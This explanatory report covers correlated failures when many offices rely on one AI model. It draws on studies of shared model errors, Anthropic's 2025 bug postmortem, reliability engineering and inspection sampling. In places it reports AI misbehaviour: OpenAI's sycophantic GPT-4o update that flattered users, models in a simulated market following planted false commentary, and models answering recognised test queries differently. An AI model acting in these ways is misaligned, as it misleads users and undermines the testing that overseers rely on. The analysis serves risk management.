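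Tieman and Markou mainly wanted to know which kind of difference between models goes with fewer shared failures. They had the models answer 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, but this barely predicted which pairs would fail together on the benchmarks. A measure based on file compression predicted this better. If a compression program can shrink two texts much further together than separately, the texts share patterns of wording and order. Tieman and Markou also compressed scrambled copies, to remove the effect of merely using the same characters. Pairs of models whose texts had fewer of these patterns in common shared fewer errors. The score for shared errors fell from 0.167 for the most similar group of pairs to 0.086 for the most different, which is still above chance.

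The rank correlation behind this result is −0.216, after controlling for capability and similarity of meaning. It was negative on all ten benchmarks, so the relationship is probably real in this group of models, but it explains only about 5% of the variation in rank. A firm could use the measure to shortlist dissimilar models, but not to predict how often two of them would fail together on supplier queries.

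More capable models seem to have more errors in common. Kim and colleagues found this in both leaderboards after controlling for which company made each model, and in a third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well the résumé matched the job description in 1,800 pairs. They also cite 2025 work by Goel and colleagues that reached the same conclusion with a different measure. Their measure corrects for accuracy, so that two good models don't count as similar just because both are usually right, and uses the probability each model gives to every possible answer. Ghanem adds that Goel and colleagues see this trend as a threat to using models to oversee other models, which matters when a firm chooses a grader.

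Nobody has established why the trend exists. One possible cause is training on overlapping data towards similar goals. A less alarming possibility is that better models have stopped making careless mistakes, which tend to be scattered, and now fail mainly on questions that are hard, misleading or wrongly marked. A larger share of their errors would then overlap, but they would make fewer errors overall, and the number of shared errors could still be falling.

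*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same trend in trading decisions instead of test answers. Seven models each chose how to trade a share in 64 invented situations. The researchers subtracted the part of each model's behaviour that followed from the gap between the share's price and its true value, then compared the remainders. These were correlated, and more strongly in pairs of more capable models. Independent remainders would cancel out in a large group, but averaging over any number of these models would still leave about half the variance of a single model's remainder.

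That study has only 21 pairs, made from seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, but the regression treats the pairs as independent observations. Tieman and Markou avoid this mistake by resampling whole models instead of pairs. The trend in Ross and colleagues' data agrees with the larger studies, but the evidence for it is weaker than their p-values of 0.001 and below imply.

They also put models into simulated markets. Each market had one family of models, plus traders who bought and sold at random. The price followed the true value more closely when more of the traders were language models, so similar behaviour was useful as long as it was based on good information. Then the researchers gave every model the same false commentary, which said that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were language models, the price was five to seven times further from the true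 value than in the comparison market. Because the commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower figure, the experiment is partly a test of whether models follow instructions from an unreliable source. The result still matters to the invoice firm, because its 50 offices may all read one payment database. If someone loads the wrong dates into it, even a careful model will repeat them to suppliers.

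The highest correlation in this literature, an average of 0.77, needs the most caution. It comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which compared the errors GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, made in forecasting 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Spiro describes the three as effectively "a single oracle with noise". However, he calculates each error by subtracting the outcome, which is 0 or 1, from the forecast. Because the outcome is the same for all three models, this alone makes their errors correlate. For example, a forecaster who always says 50% and one who always says 40% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any insight or bias. The models may still be very similar, but the 0.77 figure does not measure how similar they are.

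### Three bugs in one service

Deployments that all use the same service can fail together, which is clear without a statistical test, but these failures can still be hard to notice. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that worsened its Claude models' answers during August and September 2025.

The first bug appeared on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for very long documents. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic between servers, which unexpectedly increased the number of misdirected requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. The other two bugs appeared with changes made on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other came from a hidden fault in a compiler,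 the software that translates code into machine instructions, and sometimes made the system discard the most likely next word.

Anthropic deployed a fix for the routing bug on 4 September, 30 days after the bug began. Users had started to complain in early August, but the company could not at first tell their reports apart from the usual complaints. Its own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The three bugs also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not seem to have a common cause.

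The invoice firm tolerates a shared fault for at most ten days, so if the fault were serious, a vendor that took 30 days to correct it would be too slow. This fault might have gone unnoticed for most of those 30 days. At a rate of 0.8%, it would have affected 80 of the fleet's 10,000 daily answers. Even if all 80 had been wrong, the overall error rate would have been about 1.8%, just below the tolerated 2%.

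A shared fault can also look like a local one. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Some users therefore got repeated bad responses while others saw nothing unusual. If this happened at the invoice firm, errors might rise in four offices and stay normal in the other 46, and engineers would waste days looking for outdated price lists in the four. They should ask the vendor before concluding that the cause is local.

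None of the three bugs involved a new model version, so a firm that had fixed and recorded its version would have seen no change to explain the errors. A customer's exposure depended more on which service ran the model. Customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services were unaffected by two of the bugs, and the routing bug affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and hardly any on Google's. When a firm lists which of its deployments might fail together, it should therefore record the service that runs each model as well as the model's name.

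### When everyone adopts the best algorithm

Offices and firms may each make a sensible decision by choosing the most accurate model and still end up collectively worse off. Economists and computer scientists call the widespread use of one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture". Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in 2021 that it can reduce overall welfare even when the shared algorithm is better for each user than any alternative. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, and Ross and colleagues both recount this result.

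Suppose that two employers each rely on their own recruiters, who wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants. A screening algorithm would wrongly reject only 10%, so both employers adopt it. If the recruiters' mistakes were independent, both employers used to wrongly reject the same 4% of qualified applicants. With the algorithm, that figure rises to 10%, because it makes the same mistakes for both. The employers can also lose. An employer whose first choice goes elsewhere moves to the next name on its list, and if all employers have the same list, none of them reassesses the good candidates it ranks too low.

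Kim and colleagues tested this theory by simulating a job market with real résumés and language models as recruiters. As predicted, employers who all used one model were the least likely to hire the best applicants. Employers did best when each used the latest model from a different company. Those models had more errors in common than models picked at random, but their higher accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity. Monoculture did benefit applicants who found a job, because those the model rated highly received several offers to choose from.

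Bommasani and colleagues call the tendency of separate systems to fail the same people "outcome homogenization". Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would have received no interview. When the employers used randomly chosen language models, about 20% received none. Every employer offered the same job, and some of those applicants were no doubt unsuitable for it, so the gap doesn't measure unfairness. It does show that applying to more places helps much less when the employers' models rank applicants similarly.

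The invoice firm could fail a supplier in the same way. Suppose one supplier bills in two currencies, which leads the model to answer its queries wrongly, and the supplier sends a query to each of 20 offices every day. Each office makes one extra error in 200 answers, which no inspector would notice, but the supplier receives 20 wrong answers a day and may stop delivering. The firm assumed that errors fall on different people when it estimated $4 per error, so it should occasionally sort the known errors by supplier as well as by office.

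### Whether a second vendor helps

Ross and colleagues argue that buying from more companies does not address the main cause of correlated failures. Once they accounted for capability, two models from the same provider were not significantly more alike than two from different providers. But they had so few pairs that they could easily have missed a moderate effect. Kim and colleagues had far more data and found one. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, having the same developer raised the rate of identical wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points, and having the same underlying architecture raised it by 7.6. Both effects are small compared with the gap of about 30 points between the average pair and random choice.

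The coding experiment supports the same conclusion. Among pairs of programs in which both failed at least once, 65% of those written with the same coding tool failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of those written with different tools. Changing the supplier makes shared mistakes of this kind slightly less common.

Cohen and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why it may not help more. A model can get an input wrong because of chance events during training, and another training run on the same data may well get it right. But if the data contained nothing relevant, every model trained on it is likely to fail in the same place, and only new data will help. Models that different vendors train on the same public text have many of the same gaps. None was trained on the invoice firm's own payment rules, so a rule missing from the instructions will be missing for all of them.

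Ambiguous instructions have a similar effect. Some of the failures that Ron and colleagues found came from a specification that allowed two ways of comparing angles, which are equivalent in theory but gave different results with the comparison function supplied. If the firm tells its assistant to state "the payment date", one vendor's model might give the day the money leaves the firm's account, and a competitor's model might do the same, when the supplier wants to know the day it will arrive. Rewriting the instruction is cheaper than hiring another vendor, and it fixes the problem for both models.

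A second vendor is much more useful against bad updates and faulty servers, which the studies of test answers don't cover. Anthropic's bugs did not affect other companies' models. If the invoice firm divided its offices equally between two vendors, it would have 300 errors a day during a fault at one of them, instead of 500, and would reach its limit of 5,000 on day 17 instead of day 10. If the vendors' faults were independent and equally frequent, the firm would have twice as many incidents, but each would add half as many errors, so it would be less likely to exceed its limit.

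The second vendor has to be nearly as good as the first. If its normal error rate were 1.5% instead of 1%, the 25 offices using it would make 25 more errors a day, costing $36,500 a year. A nine-day shared fault costs $14,400 in extra errors, so the firm would need more than two such faults a year to break even, not counting the cost of a second acceptance test and a second set of records. For most low-criticality roles, it is probably better to use one good model everywhere and keep a tested alternative ready to switch on.

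A check that does not use a language model can add more independence than using another vendor's model. Ghanem lists what two AI systems may share, including training data, ancestry, training methods, tools and instructions, and notes that changing vendors affects only some of these. Ordinary software that compares the date in each reply with the date in the payment record would catch a misread date from any model, but not a wrong date in the record itself.

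The firm can measure how often two models fail together on its own work. Ghanem suggests dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. A result above 1 means that they tend to fail together. He proposes this for a model that writes code and another that checks it, but the same calculation works for two vendors' models. Suppose that clerks send 1,000 past queries to both models, and each gets ten wrong. If the models failed independently, the expected number of shared errors would be 0.1, and two or more would occur in fewer than one in 200 such tests. Even two shared errors would therefore be good evidence that the models tend to fail together, although the sample is too small to show how strongly. The clerks should also note whether the two wrong answers to the same query match. If they usually differ, the firm can find many of these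 errors by comparing the models' replies.

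## Allowing for shared faults in limits and updates

In the invoice example, which uses invented figures, shared faults do not change the average number of errors, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the parts depend on each other. But they make the number vary more from year to year. The firm has several years with few errors and then one with very many, which a limit based on the average does not allow for.

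### The effective number of deployments

To measure the effect, one can ask how many independent offices would have the same spread of losses as the 50 correlated ones. Suppose that the losses of each of N offices have the same variance σ² (a standard measure of spread), and that r is the correlation between any two offices. It is 0 if their losses are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The variance of the fleet's total loss is the sum of the N separate variances, plus rσ² for each of the N(N − 1) ways of pairing one office with another:

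Var(total) = Nσ² + N(N − 1)rσ² = Nσ²(1 + (N − 1)r)

Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average loss per office. For n independent offices, that variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of deployments:

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

With 50 offices and a correlation of 0.2, this is 50 divided by 10.8, or about 4.6.

| Correlation r | 50 offices count as | 500 offices count as |
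|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 500 |
| 0.02 | 25.3 | 45.5 |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 9.8 |
| 0.2 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A correlation of 0.02 is too small to notice by comparing two offices, but it halves the effective number of offices in a fleet of 50. Adding offices soon stops helping, because the variance of the average never falls below rσ², so the effective number never exceeds 1/r. For the trading models that Ross and colleagues tested, r was roughly 0.5, so however many were used, they would count as no more than about two independent models.

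The effective number helps a firm decide how much money to keep in reserve, but it is a poor guide to the worst single event, because a fleet of 50 offices that counts as 4.6 can still have a fault in all 50 at once.

### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers have a simple way to separate the faults that strike everywhere from the rest. The beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, is perhaps the most common approach across industries, according to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of university lecture slides. It splits each component's failure rate λ (lambda) into two parts:

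λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

β (beta) is the fraction of a component's failures whose cause is common to the whole group. Under the model's assumptions, every component fails when one of these failures occurs.

Suppose that each invoice office has one fault a year on average and that β is 10%. Each office then has 0.9 local faults a year, which makes 45 across the fleet. The remaining 0.1 a year is the same event for all 50 offices, so a shared fault happens once in ten years. A local fault adds 8 errors a day and a shared one adds 400. If nobody corrects them for 30 days, they cost the following, on top of the firm's normal errors:

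| | Local fault | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency in the fleet | 45 a year | One in ten years |
| Extra errors over 30 days | 240 | 12,000 |
| Cost of one fault | $960 | $48,000 |
| Average cost per year | $43,200 | $4,800 |

The two averages add up to $48,000 a year, the same as 50 local faults would cost if the offices shared nothing. But most years have no shared fault and cost about $43,200, while a year with one costs about $91,200. A manager who ranked problems by average yearly cost would put nine-tenths of the effort into local faults, even though no single local fault could exceed the firm's $20,000 limit and the shared fault would cost more than twice that much.

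If faults arrive at random, β is also the correlation between any two offices' yearly fault counts. The 50 offices are therefore equivalent to 8.5 independent ones, and the standard deviation of the yearly cost is about $16,500 instead of $6,800.

Engineers mostly use the model to work out how much a backup improves reliability. Suppose two identical gas detectors can each raise the alarm, and their failures stay hidden until a periodic test. If each has a 1% chance of failing between tests and β is 10%, Rausand and Lundteigen's formula gives an average chance of about 27 in a million that both are out of order because of separate failures, and 500 in a million because of a common one. A third detector would nearly eliminate the first risk but leave the second unchanged. Adding copies of the same language model likewise leaves their shared faults in place.

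The all-or-nothing assumption is crude. NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for its analysts, describes the more detailed model the agency uses, which has separate probabilities for two, three or more components failing together. It adds that the beta-factor model may still be useful where information about common-cause failures is scarce, as it is for AI.

A modified beta factor method allows for faults that affect only part of a fleet. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) applies it to eight identical processors in a reactor's emergency shutdown system. All eight run the same software, so they form one group with its own β. The processors are also arranged in four pairs that each receive their own sensor readings, so each pair forms a further group with another β. Similarly, an invoice office could belong to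 a group of 50 offices that use the vendor's model and to a group of ten that use one country's tax table.

### Where the shared fraction comes from

Rausand and Lundteigen name three sources for β: expert judgement, checklists and records of real failures. The best-known checklist is in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety electronics. Its 37 questions cover topics such as physical separation, staff training and diversity of design. The total score sets β between 0.5% and 5% for the logic unit, or between 1% and 10% for sensors and the devices that act on their signals. Critics say many questions are ambiguous and the scores look arbitrary. Making only one or two of the recommended improvements leaves β unchanged, so the checklist gives engineers little reason to make them.

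Records of shared faults are thin even in the nuclear industry, which has collected them for decades. According to the NRC, a review of the American database found 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021, only about 10% of which involved similar components in different reactor units. The agency took this as a sign that units at one site are less closely linked than its models had assumed. Until it has better estimates, it tells analysts to multiply the figures for failures across units by 0.1 and to treat the result as a key uncertainty.

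For software, Shorthill and colleagues found too little data to estimate β. They adapted an older hardware checklist, raising its highest possible score from 0.3 to 0.999 and giving more weight to whether the programs and their inputs differ. For the group of eight processors, the hardware β was 0.045 and the software β was 0.429. Once the β for each pair was added, only 0.3% of a processor's software failures were not shared with other processors. Identical programs would be expected to share most failures, but the researchers also assumed this when they chose the weights, and they say that the result matches their assumptions, so the figures express a reasoned opinion.

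No comparable count of faults seems to exist for AI deployments. The studies of different models giving the same wrong answers measure agreement on test questions, not the share of an office's faults that have a fleet-wide cause. A β of 10% is probably too low for the invoice firm, because its offices share the model, the instructions and the vendor's servers, and differ only in some of their data.

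The firm will not soon learn from its own records how often shared faults occur. If a fleet runs for two years without a shared fault, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 1.5 such faults a year. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one every ten years would take 30 years without a shared fault. Until a shared fault happens, the records will also show almost no correlation between offices, and a manager might conclude that the offices are independent.

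β affects only how often shared faults occur, so the firm can work out the size of one without knowing β. A shared fault that lasts 30 days costs $48,000 whatever the value of β. With a β of 1%, the firm would have one such fault a century, at an average cost of $480 a year, and with a β of 43% it would have one every 2.3 years, at about $20,600 a year. The firm should therefore base its limits on the size of a shared fault and use β only to judge how much to spend on preventing one.

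### Limits for the office and the fleet

The first task is to list everything that more than one office depends on and, for each item, how many offices a fault would affect. The invoice firm's list might look like this, assuming as before that a fault raises the error rate to 5%.

| Dependency | Offices | Extra errors a day | Who can reverse a bad change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's servers | 50 | 400 | The vendor |
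| Model version | 50 | 400 | The vendor, or the firm if it can select an older version |
| Instructions to the model (the prompt) | 50 | 400 | The manager who owns the assistant |
| Payment records the model looks up | 50 | 400 | The accounts department |
| Tax table for one country | 10 | 80 | That country's finance team |
| One office's price list | 1 | 8 | The office |

The entries in the last column are often unexpected. Someone in accounts who renames a field in the payment records may not know that an AI system reads it, and the assistant's owner may not know whom to call. The list should also identify the model underlying each product, since two products from different suppliers may run on the same one.

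Next, the firm needs a limit for the fleet as well as one for each office. A sensible limit for each office would be 300 errors between corrections, which a local fault would reach on day 30. Dividing the firm's 5,000 errors equally would lower that limit to 100, which a local fault would reach on day 10, but finding every local fault that early is hardly worth the effort, because letting one run 20 days longer costs only $640. With a limit of 300, however, the 50 offices could make 15,000 errors without any of them exceeding its limit, so the fleet needs a separate limit of 5,000, which a shared fault would reach on day 10.

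The looser office limit uses up some of the fleet's allowance. If 45 local faults a year last 30 days each, three or four offices are faulty at any moment, and the fleet makes about 130 errors a day instead of 100.

Someone also has to add up the offices' figures. An office manager who sees ten errors a day instead of two will look for a local cause, and 50 managers might do so at the same time. A simple alarm could be based on how many offices report a new fault in the same week. With 45 local faults a year, two or more in a week is common. Five or more would happen by chance in only about one week in 500, so the owner should treat five or more as a shared fault until someone shows otherwise. If the firm staggers its inspections so that inspectors sample some offices every day, the alarm can sound before most offices are due for inspection.

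Finally, the firm should classify the role again, considering the whole fleet together, much as the nuclear sensitivity study raises every failure rate at once. If the firm grew to 500 offices, each office would work as before, but a shared fault would cause 5,000 errors a day and reach the limit on the first day. The firm would have to find and reverse faults within hours, divide the fleet so no single fault could reach all of it, or accept that the role is no longer low-criticality.

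Harm that is reversible when one error occurs may also become irreversible when many occur at once. A supplier who receives a wrong payment date can phone the office and have it corrected. If thousands receive wrong dates on the same morning, most won't get through, and the office may not be able to correct every date in time.

### Comparing the remedies

The firm has five main ways to limit a shared fault. The cost of manual work in this table is based on $4 for each reply a clerk writes, which is also an invented figure.

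| Remedy | Benefit | Main cost | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating five offices first | A bad update adds 40 errors a day instead of 400 | Checking replies, and a delay for good updates | Faults that do not come from the firm's own updates |
| Pinning the model version | The vendor cannot change the model unannounced | Missing the vendor's improvements | Bad servers, instructions or data |
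| Quick return to the old version | Saves $1,600 for each day gained | Keeping the old version ready | Faults already present in the old version |
| A second model on standby | Work continues when the vendor has a fault | Another acceptance test, repeated regularly | Faults in shared instructions or data |
| Manual fallback | Clerks can answer without any model | $40,000 a day at full volume | Errors in the payment records themselves |

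### Updating a few offices first

Updating five offices first is usually the best value. Those offices send 1,000 replies a day, so inspectors can check 299 replies after the first day. They would expect to find about 3 errors if the update is harmless and 15 if it has raised the error rate to 5%. By then, the harmful update would have caused only 40 extra errors, costing $160. The check costs $598 and a shared fault that lasts nine days costs $14,400, so paying for the check each time is worthwhile only if more than about one update in 24 would cause such a fault. The firm can avoid most of the cost of the check by taking that week's routine sample from the updated offices.

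The pilot should compare its five offices with offices that still have the old version. If a new tax rule makes suppliers' questions harder during the pilot, errors will rise in both groups, and that rise should not be attributed to the update. The five offices should also handle a representative mix of work, because a pilot in offices that never receive foreign-currency invoices cannot detect an update that mishandles them.

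A pilot can still fail if people measure the wrong thing, as OpenAI found in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It tried to please users by flattering them, agreeing with their doubts and encouraging anger or impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's statement about withdrawing the update.

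The company's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), shows that the update had passed several kinds of test. Scores on standard sets of questions were generally good. OpenAI also gave the new model to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of other users, and the group seemed to like it. Some experts who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off, but none of the tests required before launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

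The trial with users failed to reveal the fault because the fault improved the measure. Among other changes, the update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. A test of whether users like the model will then reward the same behaviour. OpenAI also suspects that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, caused the fault in combination. A firm that tests a new prompt and a new data source separately should therefore also test them together.

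The invoice assistant could develop a similar fault. Suppose an update made it agree with any supplier who insisted that a payment was overdue. Pleased suppliers would complain less, so a pilot judged by complaints would look like a success. The firm could catch the fault by including test queries in which the supplier is wrong and checking the replies against the payment records.

### Returning to the old version

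OpenAI reversed the release quickly. It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April, finished on Friday, and watched the results for two days. By Sunday it knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. On Tuesday its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that free users had the old version back and that paying users would have it later that day (The Decoder, 2025).

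The episode lasted about five days. A fault of that length at the invoice firm would add 2,000 errors and cost $8,000, well within the limit. But OpenAI had just changed the model and was watching for problems, whereas Anthropic needed 30 days to find and fix its routing bug. OpenAI's release took only about a day, so the update reached everyone before the company recognised the problem. A slower release would have exposed fewer people. Limiting exposure matters more for ChatGPT than for invoices because, as OpenAI acknowledges, many people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, where one bad answer can do serious harm.

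The invoice firm can copy the two-step response. Its owner could first change the instructions, such as by telling the assistant to pass all questions about short payments to a clerk, and then restore the old version. To restore it quickly, the firm must store the old model version, prompt and data settings as a set, because an old prompt may not work with a new data source. It should practise the switch in one office. Restoring the old version will also bring back its mistakes, including any the update was meant to fix.

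Pinning a version makes all this easier because the firm chooses the day of each change, whereas OpenAI expected its update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. A firm that pins still has to move every office when the vendor retires the old version, and if it waits until the last day, it will have to update all 50 at once.

### A second model or manual work

The evidence on vendor diversity suggests that a standby model from another vendor helps mainly against the first vendor's bad updates and server faults. The invoice firm would find it hard to justify a standby on average cost. If inspectors notice a nine-day fault after six days, switching to the standby would save at most the last three days' losses, or $4,800. With one shared fault in ten years, that is worth $480 a year, less than the $598 it costs to check 299 of the standby's replies once a year. If β were 43%, the saving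 would be about $2,060 a year and the standby would probably pay for itself. Whatever the average saving, the firm would have a good reason to keep a standby if it doubted that its vendor would fix a serious fault within ten days.

Manual work is the only remedy that does not depend on any model, but it is also the most expensive. Answering all 10,000 queries by hand would cost $40,000 a day, while the errors from a shared fault at 5% cost $2,000 a day. Leaving the faulty assistant running is therefore usually cheaper than replacing it with clerks, but stopping it makes sense if the errors are unusually harmful or the firm is about to reach its limit.

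Even then, most of the queries can wait. If one in 20 is urgent, clerks could answer those 500 for $2,000 a day and leave the other 9,500 in the queue. After a two-day stoppage, 19,000 queries would be waiting. If the firm had capped each office at 300 replies a day, the repaired assistant would need about four days to catch up. The owner might be tempted to lift the cap just after a fault, when the firm most needs it.

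## Drawing the inspection sample

A limit on accumulated errors works only if somebody notices a fault in time. Where a firm has cut its tests and nobody watches the system work, noticing a fault depends mostly on the inspection sample. Whoever draws the sample has to decide what counts as one item, which log the items come from, whether every item has the same chance of selection, how many to check, and how many errors should raise an alarm.

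Manufacturers settled most of these questions in the 20th century. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), a military standard no longer in force, covers services, records and administrative procedures as well as goods. Its sampling plans are meant for error rates of 0.01% or more and don't suit work that tolerates only a few errors per million, so they fit low-criticality roles fairly well.

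### One item and one log

In the military standard, an item can be a single article, a pair, a length of material or an operation, as long as an inspector can class it as right or wrong. For a language model, the choice of item affects the measured error rate. Suppose a query takes four replies to settle and 1% of replies are wrong. If the errors are independent, about 3.9% of conversations contain at least one. A firm that counts conversations will then report nearly four times the error rate of a firm that counts replies, even if both use the same model for the same work. Either unit is acceptable, but the tolerated error rate has to be defined in the same unit.

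In the invoice example, whose figures are invented, one item is one query and its reply. A reply with both a wrong date and a wrong amount counts as one wrong item. The standard also lets inspectors count errors per hundred items, which makes more sense for long documents that may contain several errors.

The log should contain everything the component finished, including empty replies and messages that failed to send. Someone should compare its total with an independent count. If the mail server sent 10,000 replies and the log holds 9,700, the software may have crashed while handling the missing 300. If all 300 were wrong, the error rate would be at least 3%, but a sample drawn from the log would include none of them.

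Inspectors usually sample from a batch, such as all the replies in a given period. The Department of Defense wanted the items in each batch to be produced under essentially the same conditions and at essentially the same time. For the invoice assistant, that means starting a new batch when the vendor updates the model.

### Random selection from finished work

In a random sample, an item's quality has no influence on whether inspectors pick it. People are bad at picking randomly. A clerk asked to choose 300 replies will probably skip the long threads and take too many from the top of the list. Taking every 33rd reply is better, but can still bias the sample if the work has a regular pattern. It is safer to have a computer pick the items after the work is finished, and to keep the random seed so that someone else can repeat the draw.

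The firm can also divide the sample among its offices in proportion to their work, then pick items at random within each office. With a sample of 300 items and 50 equally busy offices, each office contributes six. This prevents a draw in which, by chance, several offices hardly appear.

Sending the assistant test queries on an announced date is a poor way to estimate its error rate, although the firm needs a set of them anyway to notice when the vendor changes the model, and the right answers are already on file. A set written before a new tax rule has no questions about that rule. An office manager who knows that inspectors will look at Thursday's replies can have a clerk read them before they go out. A language model may also recognise a test query by its tidy wording and answer it differently from a real one. Drawing the sample from finished work avoids this special treatment, because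 inspectors choose the replies after they have been sent.

### Two risks and the curve that connects them

In acceptance sampling, inspectors check a random sample from a batch and accept the batch if the sample contains no more than a set number of errors. They risk rejecting a batch from a system that is working normally (the producer's risk) or accepting one from a system that is too unreliable (the consumer's risk).

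Both risks depend on the sample size n and on c, the largest number of errors that inspectors will accept. If the true error rate is p and errors are independent, the chance of accepting the batch is the sum of the chances of finding 0, 1, 2 and so on up to c errors:

P(accept) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k = 0 to c

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n items are wrong. Plotting the chance of acceptance against the error rate p gives the plan's operating-characteristic curve. The ideal curve drops straight from 100% to 0% at the tolerated error rate, but only checking every item achieves this. Sampling gives a sloped curve, which gets steeper as the sample grows.

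The table gives points on the curves of three plans, as the chance that a batch passes.

| True error rate | 149 items, no errors allowed | 300 items, up to 7 errors | 1,335 items, up to 18 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 99% | 92% |
| 1.5% | 11% | 91% | 38% |
| 2% | 5% | 75% | 5% |
| 3% | 1% | 32% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | under 0.1% | 2% | under 0.1% |

The error-free sample protects the firm against a 2% error rate as well as the largest sample does, but it rejects most batches from a normal system. The largest sample, which allows 18 errors in 1,335 items, passes a system with a 1% error rate about nine times in ten and one with a 2% error rate one time in twenty. It has to be this large because the two rates are close together. At $2 an item, it would cost $2,670 to check, against $600 for the middle plan.

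The middle plan can't distinguish 1% from 2%, since a system at the tolerated rate passes three times in four. It distinguishes 1% from 5% very well, and the invoice firm mainly needs to find a shared fault of that size quickly. After five rounds, the firm will have graded 1,500 replies, which is enough to test the system against the tolerated rate, provided that nobody has changed it in the meantime.

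### Three hundred replies from fifty offices

With 300 items from all 50 offices, the invoice firm would expect three errors in a normal round and 15 during a shared fault. If it raises the alarm at eight errors, it will have a false alarm in about 1% of normal rounds and detect a shared fault about 98% of the time. Raising the threshold to ten would cut false alarms to about 0.1% of normal rounds, but inspectors would detect a shared fault only about 93% of the time. A false alarm takes only some of an engineer's time, while each extra day of a shared fault costs $1,600, so eight seems the better choice.

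The pooled sample works well for detecting shared faults because such a fault raises the error rate in every office at once. The same correlation between offices reduces the effective number of deployments, which makes the fleet's losses harder to predict.

Sampling six replies from each office hardly helps inspectors find faults confined to one office. If an office has a 5% error rate, its six replies will contain no errors 74% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, inspectors would need 59 replies from that office. Sampling that many from all 50 offices would mean checking 2,950 replies, which would cost $5,900 a round.

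Checking the extra 2,650 replies is poor value. Even if each local fault lasts 30 days, a year's local faults cost the whole firm about $43,200. The extra checks would cost $5,300 per round, so about eight rounds would cost as much as the faults. Staff at the office that receives the complaints are also likely to notice a local fault sooner than a central inspector.

A single error in six replies is also weak evidence of a fault, because about three of the 50 offices will have one by chance in a normal round. Inspectors learn more by keeping a running total of errors for each office. After ten rounds, each total covers 60 replies. Flagging every office with three or more errors would then catch 58% of the offices with a fault and wrongly flag about one of the others.

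Similar totals are useful for groups of offices. If ten offices rely on the same faulty tax table, the pooled sample would contain five or six errors on average and reach eight only about 18% of the time. If inspectors count those ten offices as a separate group, they have 60 replies in a single round, so the 58% applies straight away. The firm's list of shared dependencies shows which groups are worth counting. Each additional group adds false alarms, so the firm shouldn't count every combination the software can produce.

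### Rare, costly errors

A few expensive errors can account for much of the average cost. Suppose the firm's $4 average combines many errors that cost about $2 with a few that cost about $200 because they concern very large payments. If 1% of queries are about such payments and the assistant gets them wrong as often as any others, those errors cause half the firm's losses. A random sample of 300 queries would contain about three about large payments. Even if the error rate for large payments rose to 5%, inspectors would find no errors in those three replies 86% of the time.

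Weighted sampling gives such items a higher chance of selection. The firm divides the log by something it knows before anyone grades a reply, such as the amount of the payment, and samples each part separately. It might take 100 replies about large payments and 200 others. Suppose that inspectors find five errors in the first group and two in the second. Adding them up gives seven errors in 300, or 2.3%, which looks worse than the tolerated rate. But large payments make up a third of the sample and only 1% of the work, so the correct estimate is

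0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 1% = 1.04%

The assistant is therefore working normally overall but may have a problem with large payments. In general, inspectors should weight each item in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. Every item must have some chance of selection, because the estimate doesn't cover work that inspectors could never have drawn. Replies that suppliers complained about are also worth reading, but inspectors should count them separately, because nobody knows how likely each was to attract a complaint.

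To estimate the total loss as precisely as possible, the firm would use Neyman allocation, which samples each group in proportion to its size multiplied by the spread of its costs. Large payments are about a hundredth of the work, but an error in one costs about a hundred times as much, so the rule would divide the 300 items almost equally, leaving only 150 for detecting ordinary faults. Using 200 for that purpose is a compromise. With an alarm at six errors, the firm would then detect a shared fault about 94% of the time instead of 98%, with false alarms in 1.6% of rounds.

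Some errors need no weighting because a single one is reason enough to act. The Department of Defense had inspectors class defects as critical, major or minor, and let them set a different limit for each class. If one of the 300 replies quotes another supplier's prices, the firm should raise the alarm at once, even if the other 299 are perfect. But an inspection sample is a poor way to find such errors. If one reply in 10,000 contained another supplier's prices, there would be a 97% chance that a sample of 300 contained no such reply. Using software to search every reply for other suppliers' names would be cheaper and far more thorough.

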